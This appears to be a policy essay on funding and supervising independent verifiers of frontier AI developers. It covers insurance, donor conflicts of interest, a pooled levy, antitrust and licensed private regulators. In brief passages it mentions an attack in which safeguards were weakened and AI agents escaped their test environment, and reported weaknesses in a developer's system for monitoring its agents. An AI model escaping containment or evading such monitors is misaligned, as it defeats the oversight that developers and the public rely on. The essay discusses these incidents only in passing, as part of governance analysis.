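The insurer with hundreds of clients on the same model also risks having them all claim at once. Suppose it insures 1,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a total loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, like fires in different towns, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. It can operate safely with perhaps $20 million or $30 million in reserve. But if every loss would come from the same flaw in the model, it would probably have many years with no claims and then one year with $1 billion of them. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs $1 billion in reserve. It would have to charge much more for tying up that money, or refuse to insure the risk.

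AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said that AI was too much of a "black box" to establish who is liable. A thorough audit might show more clearly what went wrong inside a developer, but losses among customers using the same model would still be correlated.

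Weil answers that insurers have priced new risks before. They covered satellite launches before they had a record of satellite losses, and sold cyber insurance while loss data was still accumulating. He argues that an insurer doesn't need to know the exact probability of an accident, as long as it can set a price at which it is willing to provide coverage. This is a fair reply for moderate losses, where a cautious insurer can survive a bad guess, but it is less convincing for a disaster that would bankrupt the insurer, because the price then reflects little of the harm the insurer can't pay for.

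Hadfield and Freedman raise a more basic problem. A liability policy covers what a developer legally owes, so an insurer can't price it without knowing when the developer would be liable. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, a court might hold the developer liable for none of the damage or for a large share of it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, similarly object to the idea that insurance without liability would make companies pay for the harm they cause others. Injured people are already suing AI developers, for example over chatbots that allegedly helped users harm themselves, but a few such cases don't settle who would pay for a catastrophe.

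Safe harbours and insurance work against each other. If certification removed a developer's liability for misuse, the developer would have no such liability to insure, and insurers would have no reason to ask for better checks. A legislature that wanted insurers to create demand for verification would have to keep developers liable for misuse.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers have created a verification market before. Weil traces Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to 1894, when it began as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Electricity was new and dangerous, and the fire insurers who backed the laboratory needed unbiased tests because they paid when buildings burned. UL earned its authority during the decades when it was accountable to those insurers.

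Manufacturers pay for safety tests of their products today. Weil thinks this works despite the apparent conflict of interest, because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. These buyers want a safety mark they can trust, which gives manufacturers a reason to pay for serious tests.

The early history of UL shows that insurers can pay for expertise about a new technology when their own money is at risk. But fire insurers already covered burnt buildings, whatever started the fire, so they needed to understand electricity. Insurers today can try to exclude AI from their policies before losses occur. UL could also test one lamp and expect others of the same design to behave similarly, whereas an AI model can behave differently in each new setting.

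The later history is an even weaker guide to frontier AI, because many of the possible victims aren't customers. An AI agent might attack a company that has never dealt with the agent's developer or user, and neither the developer nor the user would suffer directly. Weil's example of car insurance fits this problem better. Nearly every American state requires car owners to insure themselves against harm they cause to others. Insurers therefore pay for many injuries to pedestrians, and they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting people. Compulsory insurance gives insurers a financial reason to care about the safety of pedestrians, who have no say in which car the driver buys.

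### Compulsory insurance instead of licensed verifiers

Weil wants to apply the same principle to frontier AI. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and insurers would take over the job that current bills give to IVOs. An insurer could employ its own specialists or hire an independent evaluator, and it could make cover conditional on the developer fixing any problems they found. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims.

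Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights (its trained parameters), which would let anyone run and modify the model. If a developer couldn't afford the premium, it would have to slow down or change its plans. Weil doesn't see this as a flaw, since a high premium would mean the insurer considered those plans very risky.

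Under this plan, the insurer would judge the risk and lose money if it judged badly. An IVO that approved a dangerous developer might lose its reputation or licence, but it wouldn't have to compensate the victims. Compulsory insurance would also make more money available to pay damages. A developer worth $10 billion can't pay $30 billion in damages, so it has no financial reason to care about the last $20 billion. If the law made it carry $20 billion of insurance, its insurer would have a reason to care about that amount and would charge the developer for the risk.

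But private insurers can't cover the worst disasters. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion and says that no private pool of capital could cover such a loss. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year, society's expected loss is $100 million a year. An insurer that could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt would have an expected loss of $5 million a year, so its premium would reflect only a twentieth of society's expected loss.

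Weil accepts this limit and suggests several additions. The law could make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, much as the owners of American nuclear reactors do under the Price-Anderson Act. The government could cover losses above a certain level, as it does for terrorism, and courts could award punitive damages after a near miss.

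The best reply to the proposal is that, for the most extreme catastrophic risks, insurers would not have the incentive that Weil says IVOs lack. He concedes that an insurer would have no more at stake in these than a paid auditor, and lawmakers want IVOs mainly to assess catastrophic risks. The government would also need expertise in AI to oversee the risks that insurers can't cover, and probably to decide how much insurance to require, although Weil argues that it could supervise insurers without such expertise.

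Weil responds that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. The Hugging Face attack involved weakened safeguards and agents that escaped their test environment, and an insurer trying to avoid an ordinary claim would want both fixed. The argument is persuasive for security and containment, but less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because there might be no smaller accidents that lead to claims before the first large one.

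The two approaches could also work together. Weil says Congress could add an insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act. An insurer could then hire a licensed IVO to examine the developer. The insurer, with its own money at stake, would oversee the ordinary risks, while the government would use the IVO's findings to deal with catastrophic ones. Developers would still face an added cost, and Congress would have to decide how much coverage a private market could provide.

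### Customers, investors and governments as buyers

Customers could make up the developer's $2 million shortfall fairly easily. One contract worth $20 million a year with a 10 per cent profit margin would be enough, if the customer would otherwise go elsewhere and could tell a thorough report from a superficial one. Ball expects developers to depend on their reputations when they sell to large companies, especially in regulated industries, and thinks a government-backed certificate might matter more to developers than an ordinary fine. But a customer can't credibly threaten to leave if none of the few frontier developers has a good report.

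So far, insurers have mainly covered AI products and the businesses that use them. Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and that Lloyd's underwriters now back cover for chatbot errors. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB sells AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized businesses. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, the claims HSB anticipates include water damage after a customer follows a chatbot's instructions for installing an appliance. These policies may encourage a business to test its chatbot, but they don't require anyone to examine the company that trained the underlying model.

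The AI Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance to verification more directly. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and offers insurance for agents that pass an audit against it. The audit can show whether a customer service agent leaks private data or makes things up. Many such agents run on a frontier developer's model, but the audit examines only the finished product, so it can't show how that developer protects its model weights or what its unreleased systems can do.

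Weil doubts that the market will extend to catastrophes on its own. A developer has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay in full, and if nobody buys the insurance, no insurer will ask for an audit. Business customers who insist on certified products could still create steady work for verifiers, but most of it would be with the companies that build on frontier models.

Investors have a similar limitation. A shareholder can lose no more than the value of its shares, so a fund that owns 5 per cent of a developer and nothing else has the same reason to skip verification as the developer's managers. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies has more to lose, because an AI accident could also damage those other companies. It could make verification a condition of investing, although a developer with plenty of other investors could refuse its money.

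Governments have a broader reason to ask for verification, because they are supposed to protect people who never bought the product. The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have had a state commission advise agencies that buy AI, but advice is much weaker than a refusal to buy an unverified model. Hadfield and Freedman say that procurement rules, like insurance, depend on clear liability law. This seems too strong, since a government can demand a report before it signs a contract whether or not anyone can sue the developer. A large public buyer could also pay for the expertise to judge the report, which most private customers can't. Its power would still depend on how much the developer wanted the contract, and on whether officials would go without the best available model if its report was bad.

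## Who pays the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act might create roughly 20 checks a year, which would cost $80 million at $4 million each. The industry can afford this, because its companies spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres. The harder problem is to pay verifiers in a way that lets them report bad news without losing their income the following year.

Verifiers now rely on developers' fees, free computing, donations and some public money. Several proposals would add a fund that all frontier developers pay into. These sources differ mainly in who can withdraw the support and how easily.

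### Fees from the developer

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hires a verifier and pays it directly. Anthropic does this with Accenture, whose AI business Faculty supplies the embedded staff. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic chose to pay directly because the work was urgent, but that it thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

Some verifiers charge developers as a matter of principle. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services to avoid subsidising private companies, and gives discounts to non-profits and public bodies. This is reasonable, because when a charity tests a product for free, its donors cover a business cost for a company that may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

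Fees also grow with the market, because each new developer that needs a check pays for its own. But the developer can hire a different verifier next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor in this position has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Suppose a verifier's income comes from two developers that each pay it $4 million a year. If it writes a harsh report about one, it could lose half that income.

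The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule out any payment that depends on the findings, and any other significant business between the verifier and the developer. It would still allow ordinary fees, so a developer could pay a fixed fee in full, whatever the report concluded, and still not hire the verifier again. The letter also calls for funding that continues after unflattering findings, but doesn't specify the source.

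### Free computing

Other verifiers, such as METR, refuse developers' money but accept free tokens, the units in which developers measure and bill model use. AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage runs, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

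The developer gives credits directly to the verifier, with no intermediary, and can stop whenever it likes. The credits are also worth more to the verifier than they cost the developer. If a verifier uses credits with a list price of $1 million that cost the developer $400,000 to supply, the developer could leave a $1 million gap in the verifier's budget by withdrawing them.

Verifiers also come to rely on this help for their everyday work. Elizabeth Barnes of METR said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that several developers gave METR free access for research even when it was not evaluating anything for them.

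Someone else could pay for much of this computing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, received $600,000 for computing from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in July 2026, as its *support us* page shows. A verifier with such a grant can buy access to released models like any other customer. But unreleased models aren't for sale, so the developer would still control the access that matters most for a check before release.

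### Donations

Most of METR's funding comes from donations by foundations, wealthy individuals and funds that pool money from many donors. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The new commitments would nearly cover the cost of 20 thorough checks in a year, but METR will also spend them on research, and they may have to last several years.

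When donations fund a verifier, a developer that dislikes a report can't cut off the money. The donor can, but a donor who wants strict checks has no reason to punish a verifier for finding a problem. The greater danger is that donors lose interest or turn to another cause. A verifier that gets much of its money from one donor could lose it quickly. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million, and few other donors could replace a grant of that size.

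Koivula and Tlaie, whose proposal for a pooled fund is discussed below, described philanthropic support in 2025 as unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent success makes it harder to call donations insufficient for a famous verifier, but they still seem unpredictable. They also don't rise automatically when there are more developers or models to examine. Donors also choose which dangers get attention, and someone who gives because they fear a catastrophe probably won't want to fund tests of whether hiring software treats job applicants fairly.

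### Donors with shares in AI companies

Some donors may have money in the industry too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the ties among AI companies, charities and the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a Forum member. Hedley previously advised OpenAI and worked at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust environmental inspectors who had the same ties to oil companies.

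A donor's investments could matter to a verifier. Suppose a donor gives a verifier $20 million a year and owns $2 billion of shares in a developer. A report that cut the developer's value by 5 per cent would cost the donor $100 million, five times the annual donation. The verifier's managers could notice this even if the donor said nothing.

Bak-Coleman's map shows that these ties exist, but not that they have changed any evaluator's findings. He says he is concerned about the structure and whether the public can trust it, not the intentions of the people involved. There is some evidence that donor-funded verifiers publish unwelcome results. In October 2026, for instance, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. But a developer has good reasons to want such weaknesses found, so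 a report that a valuable model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of independence.

People involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that the standard can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation.

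Verifiers could fix some of this themselves by publishing their main donors' holdings in AI companies and forbidding staff to discuss jobs with a developer they are examining. METR has already tightened its rules on donations. Barnes's post says METR was open to donations from some employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations from employees of frontier developers. But no disclosure rule can remove the pressure of needing the developer's permission to return.

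### Public money

Governments already pay for a little of this work. METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute also supports METR. The money goes from taxpayers to a public body and then to the verifier as a contract or grant, so a minister or legislature can stop it but a developer can't.

There is a good case for publicly funding checks against catastrophes. In the running example, the thorough check prevents so much harm to outsiders that it would be worth buying with public money even if the developer paid nothing. But taxpayers would then be paying to make a very rich company's product safe. FAR.AI's objection to free work is about the same problem on a smaller scale.

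Public money also makes verifiers depend on politics. A government that sees its AI companies as national champions may not want to pay for reports that delay them. President Trump recently praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, and signalled that he would leave the companies alone. A verifier that depended on an annual federal grant could reasonably worry that the next budget would cut its funding.

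In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommends that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding for them, so that none depends on any single developer. Governments would also support new organisations that want to become evaluators. To qualify, evaluators would have to certify their independence, which could mean disclosing their funding, pay, shares, board seats and employment. The framework mentions a common industry fund as a possible further safeguard. In the long run, Anthropic would like a government agency to be able to do the evaluations itself, perhaps replacing private evaluators altogether.

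The framework doesn't specify the amount of funding, how to share the cost or who would administer the money. Developers would have to start hiring evaluators within six months of the law's enactment. A government could hardly design a fund, collect the money and choose verifiers in that time, so most developers would probably pay their evaluators directly at first, as Anthropic now pays Accenture.

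### Koivula and Tlaie's fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a pooled fund in more detail. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which goes mostly on data centres and chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money. Philanthropists could also contribute to the fund.

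An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. It would choose and pay the verifiers, so the developer would have no say in who examined it. Brundage has suggested a similar rule, that "auditees can pay but not select". To qualify, a verifier would need good security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The fund would keep a list of approved methods and update it as the technology changed. Verifiers would have to stop examining a developer after a set period, much as auditors of listed companies in Britain do.

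As further protections, Koivula and Tlaie propose having more than one person check each piece of work, giving verifiers a safe way to report interference, and sanctioning companies that retaliate. They don't say who would impose the sanctions. A voluntary fund could threaten to expel a company, but the company would then also save the money it had been contributing.

The fund's main advantage is that a verifier risks less income by angering a developer. If five developers pay equal shares and one leaves over a verifier's report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, and the loss is spread over all the verifiers it supports. The verifier that wrote the report might barely notice, whereas under direct fees it would lose everything the developer paid it.

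### What the levy would raise

Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they say is close to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms. They put the top companies' annual capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion, and 0.05 per cent of that is $9.5 million to $50 million, which matches their estimate.

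But those spending figures seem to cover everything the companies build, while the proposed levy would apply only to spending on general-purpose AI. Amazon's capital spending, for example, includes warehouses. If half of a company's $100 billion went to general-purpose AI, it would owe $25 million.

Spending has also grown a lot since then. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. At 0.05 per cent of that total, the four would pay $362.5 million, or about $91 million each on average. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported in July, so it alone would owe about $110 million, more than twice the top of the original range.

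The levy would now raise more than four times the $80 million needed for 20 thorough checks. Even if only a quarter of the $725 billion counted as spending on general-purpose AI, it would raise $91 million. A rate of about 0.011 per cent on the full amount would pay for the 20 checks. The fund could charge much less than Koivula and Tlaie proposed, or keep their rate and use the surplus to train specialists and develop better tests.

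### Which spending to count

Capital spending is a poor measure of how much frontier AI a company develops, though it's easy to find in the company's accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. When a developer rents a data centre, the building and chips count as the owner's capital spending, and the developer's rent doesn't count. If two developers trained similar models, one that built $20 billion worth of data centres would owe $10 million, while one that rented the same computing would owe nothing.

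The cloud company might recover the levy by charging its customers more, so the developer would pay some of it. But the company would probably also raise prices for customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, such as a hospital that stores its records there.

The fund could instead charge developers according to what they spend on AI research or what they earn from AI. Anthropic's framework would use both figures to decide which companies need an evaluator. It covers those that train large enough models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The table shows how each possible basis would divide a total charge of $80 million among three invented developers. The Builder owns its data centres, the Renter doesn't, and the Start-up has not released a product yet.

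| Base for the levy | Builder | Renter | Start-up | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $90 billion, pays $72 million | $10 billion, pays $8 million | None, pays nothing | 0.08 per cent |
| AI research spending | $20 billion, pays $32 million | $25 billion, pays $40 million | $5 billion, pays $8 million | 0.16 per cent |
| AI revenue | $30 billion, pays $30 million | $50 billion, pays $50 million | None, pays nothing | 0.10 per cent |

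If fees are based on capital spending, the Renter pays only a tenth of the cost, though it does the most research. Basing fees on revenue corrects this, and auditors already check revenue, but the Start-up still pays nothing. This is a serious gap, because a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally long before it sells anything.

Research spending is the best of the three, because it rises when a developer trains more models or runs more experiments, whether or not it owns the computers. But companies have some freedom in deciding what counts as research. A company that also sells advertising or phones would have to separate its AI research from everything else, and would have an incentive to keep the AI figure low. A law like the FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem, because officials would already need to know how much each company spends on AI development to tell which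 duties apply to it.

### How a fund can create demand

A fund that pays verifiers' fees can make checks worthwhile for developers that would not buy them on their own. Suppose a thorough check costs $4 million and saves the developer $2 million in expected losses. If $3 million of the cost is the verifier's fee and the rest is the developer's staff time and delay, the check costs the developer only $1 million once the fund pays the fee. The developer's contribution to the fund doesn't affect its choice, because it pays the same amount whether or not it accepts the check.

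The fund could also tell a good check from a bad one. A customer who reads one report a year can't easily judge it, but a fund that buys 20 can employ specialists to compare them, and it would have no reason to pay for a superficial check. The fund's administrator may still become lazy or eager to please contributors, and unlike an insurer, it loses nothing when a bad report leads to an accident.

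The fund can also help create supply by setting its budget years ahead. Suppose a verifier needs to spend $6 million on a laboratory and staff to test models' knowledge of biology, and expects to earn $2 million a year from the work after running costs. It needs three years of business to recover the money, so a one-year contract would leave it at risk of a loss. If the fund has promised to buy such tests for five years, the verifier can expect to earn $10 million and can show the promise to a bank or investor. This would help overcome the investor reluctance that panellists described at Fathom's Paris workshop.

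The budget should therefore not simply rise and fall with income from the levy. Capital spending by the four large companies rose by 77 per cent in a year, and it could fall as sharply if the AI boom ended. Developers would still be running powerful models after a crash and might have less money for their own safety work. A fund that saved part of its income in good years could still meet its commitments to verifiers when levy income fell.

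A developer can still refuse to admit the verifier. It might turn down even a free check because it fears bad publicity or a delayed release, which could easily cost it more than the $1 million in the example. The fund therefore works best alongside a legal duty to admit the verifier.

### Free-riding

A voluntary fund has a further weakness. Suppose five developers each pay $16 million into an $80 million fund, and the checks it buys are worth $150 million to them in total, because there are fewer accidents and the public trusts the industry more. If they share this benefit equally, each gains $30 million, or $14 million after its payment.

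Suppose one developer leaves. The fund shrinks to $64 million, and the total benefit falls proportionally, to $120 million, or $24 million for each developer. The developer that left still gets its $24 million but pays nothing, which economists call free-riding, and is $10 million better off than before. The other four have the same incentive to leave, but if they all do, the fund disappears and everyone is worse off than when everyone paid.

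The example assumes that a company outside the fund still benefits from the industry's better reputation. The fund could refuse to examine that company's models, but this would be a weak punishment for a developer that didn't want to be examined. Customers might put more pressure on the company if the fund published a list of contributors. Each company could also promise to pay only if the others did, which would remove the gain from leaving as long as everyone believed the promise. A new competitor that had never joined would still have lower costs than the contributors.

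The surest solution is to make the contribution compulsory. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse funded by an opt-in fee, so it would have to persuade companies that membership was worth more than the fee.

### What antitrust law requires

A fund shared by competing companies could also become a way to limit competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law has a similar rule. Neither stops competitors from sharing the cost of a safety test.

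For example, five developers that buy nearly all frontier verification could use the fund to agree never to pay more than $2 million for a check. They could agree to keep out a verifier that had embarrassed one of them, or write the fund's rules so that a new developer couldn't join. They might also learn from one another's applications when each planned to release its next model.

A company can use a safety body against its competitors. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a widely used safety code for boilers. An executive of a leading maker of boiler safety devices sat on one of the society's committees and helped arrange a letter suggesting that a smaller competitor's device was unsafe. His company then used the letter to win customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust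 law.

Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would ease antitrust concerns. It probably would, if the administrator negotiated the prices, chose the verifiers and kept each developer's spending and release plans secret from the others. Developers should remain free to hire other verifiers, and newcomers should be able to join on the same terms. Companies could safely advise the fund on how to test a model, but they should not vote on which verifier gets the work. A levy imposed by Congress would carry less legal risk than a voluntary one, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with their competitors.

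### Boiler owners and the AI Safety Fund

Koivula and Tlaie draw inspiration from the history of steam boiler inspection. In 1865 a boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first TÜV, one of the German inspection organisations that now test products ranging from cars to medical devices.

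The boiler owners' association shows that businesses can organise their own inspections without waiting for the state. But boiler owners had a stronger reason to join than AI developers do. An explosion could destroy the owner's factory, and a business that stayed out of the association would miss its inspections and insurance. With AI, much of the damage can fall on people other than the developer, and a developer can still benefit when its competitors are careful. The entrepreneurs also acted only after an explosion, so their example isn't evidence that AI companies will set up a fund before a disaster.

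The AI industry has already tried pooling money on a small scale. The Frontier Model Forum set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from its four founding companies and several philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund gives research grants, including for work on new ways to evaluate models, so it has never bought regular audits. It has made two rounds of grants, and the Forum chose the second-round recipients from more than 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

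The non-profit Meridian Institute administered the fund at first, with advice from a committee of independent experts. Koivula and Tlaie cite this arrangement as a precedent for their own plan, but Meridian had announced in June 2025, a month before they published, that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, has managed the money directly since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page, and plans to spend what remains on narrowly defined research projects.

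The AI Safety Fund is about as large as the smallest annual contribution that Koivula and Tlaie expected from a single company. It could have paid for two thorough checks at $4 million each. The fund shows that competing developers can pool money and find plenty of researchers who want it. But nothing obliged them to contribute again, and when the independent administrator closed, control passed to a body that the developers had founded. Congress could avoid both problems by making the levy compulsory and having a public body collect it, much as American law already makes listed companies pay for the body that oversees their auditors.

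## The body that licenses and supervises verifiers

Even if a levy gives verifiers a steady income and a law sends developers to them, a developer can still choose the superficial $1 million check. Most plans therefore rely on a supervisor to keep verifiers strict. The supervisor could be a government agency, a body created by law for the purpose, or an industry-run association.

### What a supervisor does

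A supervisor first has to decide what verifiers should look for. It can set an outcome standard, such as "the model must not help an untrained person make a biological weapon", and let verifiers work out how to test it. Or it can set an audit standard, such as "three biologists must spend 200 hours trying to get such help from the model". The audit standard is easier to enforce because anyone can count the hours, but 200 hours may be too few for next year's model. The outcome standard lasts longer, but somebody still has to decide how much help is too much.

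China's standard for generative AI sets numerical targets for one outcome, how often a model refuses questions. Developers must keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer (Hadfield and Clark, 2026, *Regulatory Markets*). The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. This is easy to check, but the developer compiles the questions, so a pass is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could get from the model. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is much less specific. It requires a company to have a responsible AI policy and objectives such as fairness, and lets the company choose the technical details.

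The supervisor decides who may act as a verifier. The British Standards Institution (BSI) began offering assessments of high-risk biometric AI, such as remote facial recognition, in October 2026. Until a public authority designates BSI as a "notified body" under the EU's AI Act, it can only help clients prepare for the official assessment, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Designation would give BSI's report legal force without changing how BSI does the work. Strict licensing requirements keep out incompetent verifiers but may leave developers with very few to hire. NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, warns in *ecosystem requirements* that the supply of capable evaluators already lags behind the technology.

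After admitting verifiers, the supervisor has to check their work and punish those that do it badly. Suppose a verifier does one check a year and could save $1 million by cutting corners, but would lose $15 million in future profit if its licence were revoked. The supervisor repeats one check in five, and a repeat exposes bad work half the time. If the supervisor revokes the licence whenever it finds bad work, a verifier that cuts corners has a 10 per cent chance of losing its licence. The expected cost is $1.5 million, more than the verifier would save, so it does the work properly. But if the supervisor revokes the licence in only half the cases it uncovers, the expected cost falls to $750,000, and the verifier makes more money by cutting corners.

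A supervisor may well hesitate to expel a verifier if there are only a few, because the verifier's clients would have nobody to examine them. It could fine the verifier instead. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, any fine above $10 million would deter the verifier in the example, provided it had the money to pay.

### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the most ambitious version of this arrangement. Hadfield proposed licensed private regulators for the global economy in a 2017 book, and the pair applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The 2026 revision leaves the licensing rules almost unchanged and adds, among other things, a detailed example about testing frontier models.

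Hadfield and Clark want to fix two problems. The first, which they call a technical deficit, is that legislatures and agencies can't turn their aims into technical requirements as fast as AI changes. Governments usually respond by leaving the details to private standards bodies, which creates the second problem, a democratic deficit. Engineers can safely write the standard for boilers because everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode. But people disagree about what counts as discrimination by a hiring system, and the engineers on the committees mostly work for companies that will have to follow the standard. The public can't easily read the standards either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had produced by summer 2022, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

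In a regulatory market, elected governments would set the outcomes and private regulators would find ways to achieve them. Each company the government wanted to regulate would have to hire a licensed private regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The private regulator could do much more than a verifier that only reports its conclusions. It could write rules, monitor the company and fine it for violations, using powers that came partly from its contract with the company and partly from the government.

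To earn a licence, a private regulator would have to show that its methods achieve the outcomes the government sets. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate. The government would then track accidents among the cars that each regulator oversees. If the cars under one regulator crashed too often, the government could attach conditions to that regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

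Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on the quality of the result, because every licensed regulator would have to achieve the same outcome. Suppose one regulator needs three weeks and 20 engineers to test a car's software, and another builds a tool that does the job equally well in three days. Companies would switch to the second regulator, and investors would have a reason to fund more such tools. Hadfield and Clark think government engineers would not have the same incentives to invent them.

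Judging regulators by outcomes works well for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but badly for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator leaves each model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a lax one leaves a 1 in 100 chance. If each oversees five models for five years, the strict regulator has about a 98 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe and the lax one about 78 per cent. A government that looked only at outcomes would probably renew both licences.

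Hadfield and Clark describe how a government could license companies to test whether frontier models would help someone make a biological weapon. The government would first announce when it expected to license these companies and when developers would have to hire one. It would appoint experts to license companies whose testing justified high confidence that the best available attacks could not make a model give such help. The experts would decide what "high confidence" meant, review the licensed companies often at first, and add specific measurements as they learned more.

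In practice the experts would be judging the testers' methods, since they could hardly wait for an attack to reveal which tester had failed. They could get closer to measuring outcomes by having a government team attack models that a tester had approved. If the team broke into far more of one tester's models than another's, that would be evidence of a difference between the testers that years without a disaster could not provide. Hadfield and Clark propose a similar trial for drones, in which officials would try to break into software that a private regulator was supposed to have secured.

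The market could also cross borders. In another of their examples, seven private regulators test facial recognition for fairness in different ways. Some examine the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of people, much like juries. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts, and a company picks one licensed in the countries where it wants to sell. A small country could rely on work that a larger one had already checked. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

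Hadfield and Clark admit that the market may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, because private regulators would have too few clients to compete for. Frontier AI is close to this limit. If five very large developers were split evenly among five regulators, each regulator would have one client and would have to close if that client left. With two regulators, competition would be weak, and revoking one licence would create a monopoly. Governments could cap market shares and make it easier for developers to switch regulators, but they can't create more developers. Regulators that also served banks, carmakers and employers could more easily survive losing an AI client, though their staff might know less about frontier models.

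### Rewarding vigilance

The government in this scheme also has to decide how to reward private regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) models the scheme as a game in which private regulators compete for AI companies and a government sets the regulators' incentives. It warns against a bounty that regulators earn only when they catch unsafe behaviour. If regulators invest in good tests, companies learn to behave safely, so regulators catch less and earn less from bounties. Regulators then cut back on testing, and companies can take risks again.

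The alternative is to reward regulators by default, except when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. A regulator whose clients are all safe still gets paid, while one that ignores problems risks losing its income. The government must be able to find what the regulator missed, so it has to repeat some of the regulator's work.

Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, doubts that governments will properly supervise a market for private verifiers. His main evidence, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, is the record of the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. An agency that held out would have lost business at once, while the penalties for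 bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

Hadfield and Clark use the same case to argue for stronger oversight. They say the law shielded the rating agencies from liability for their mistakes and no government body formally supervised them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had decided since the 1970s whose ratings counted under its rules. This was something like licensing the agencies, but Congress didn't give the SEC power to inspect them until 2006.

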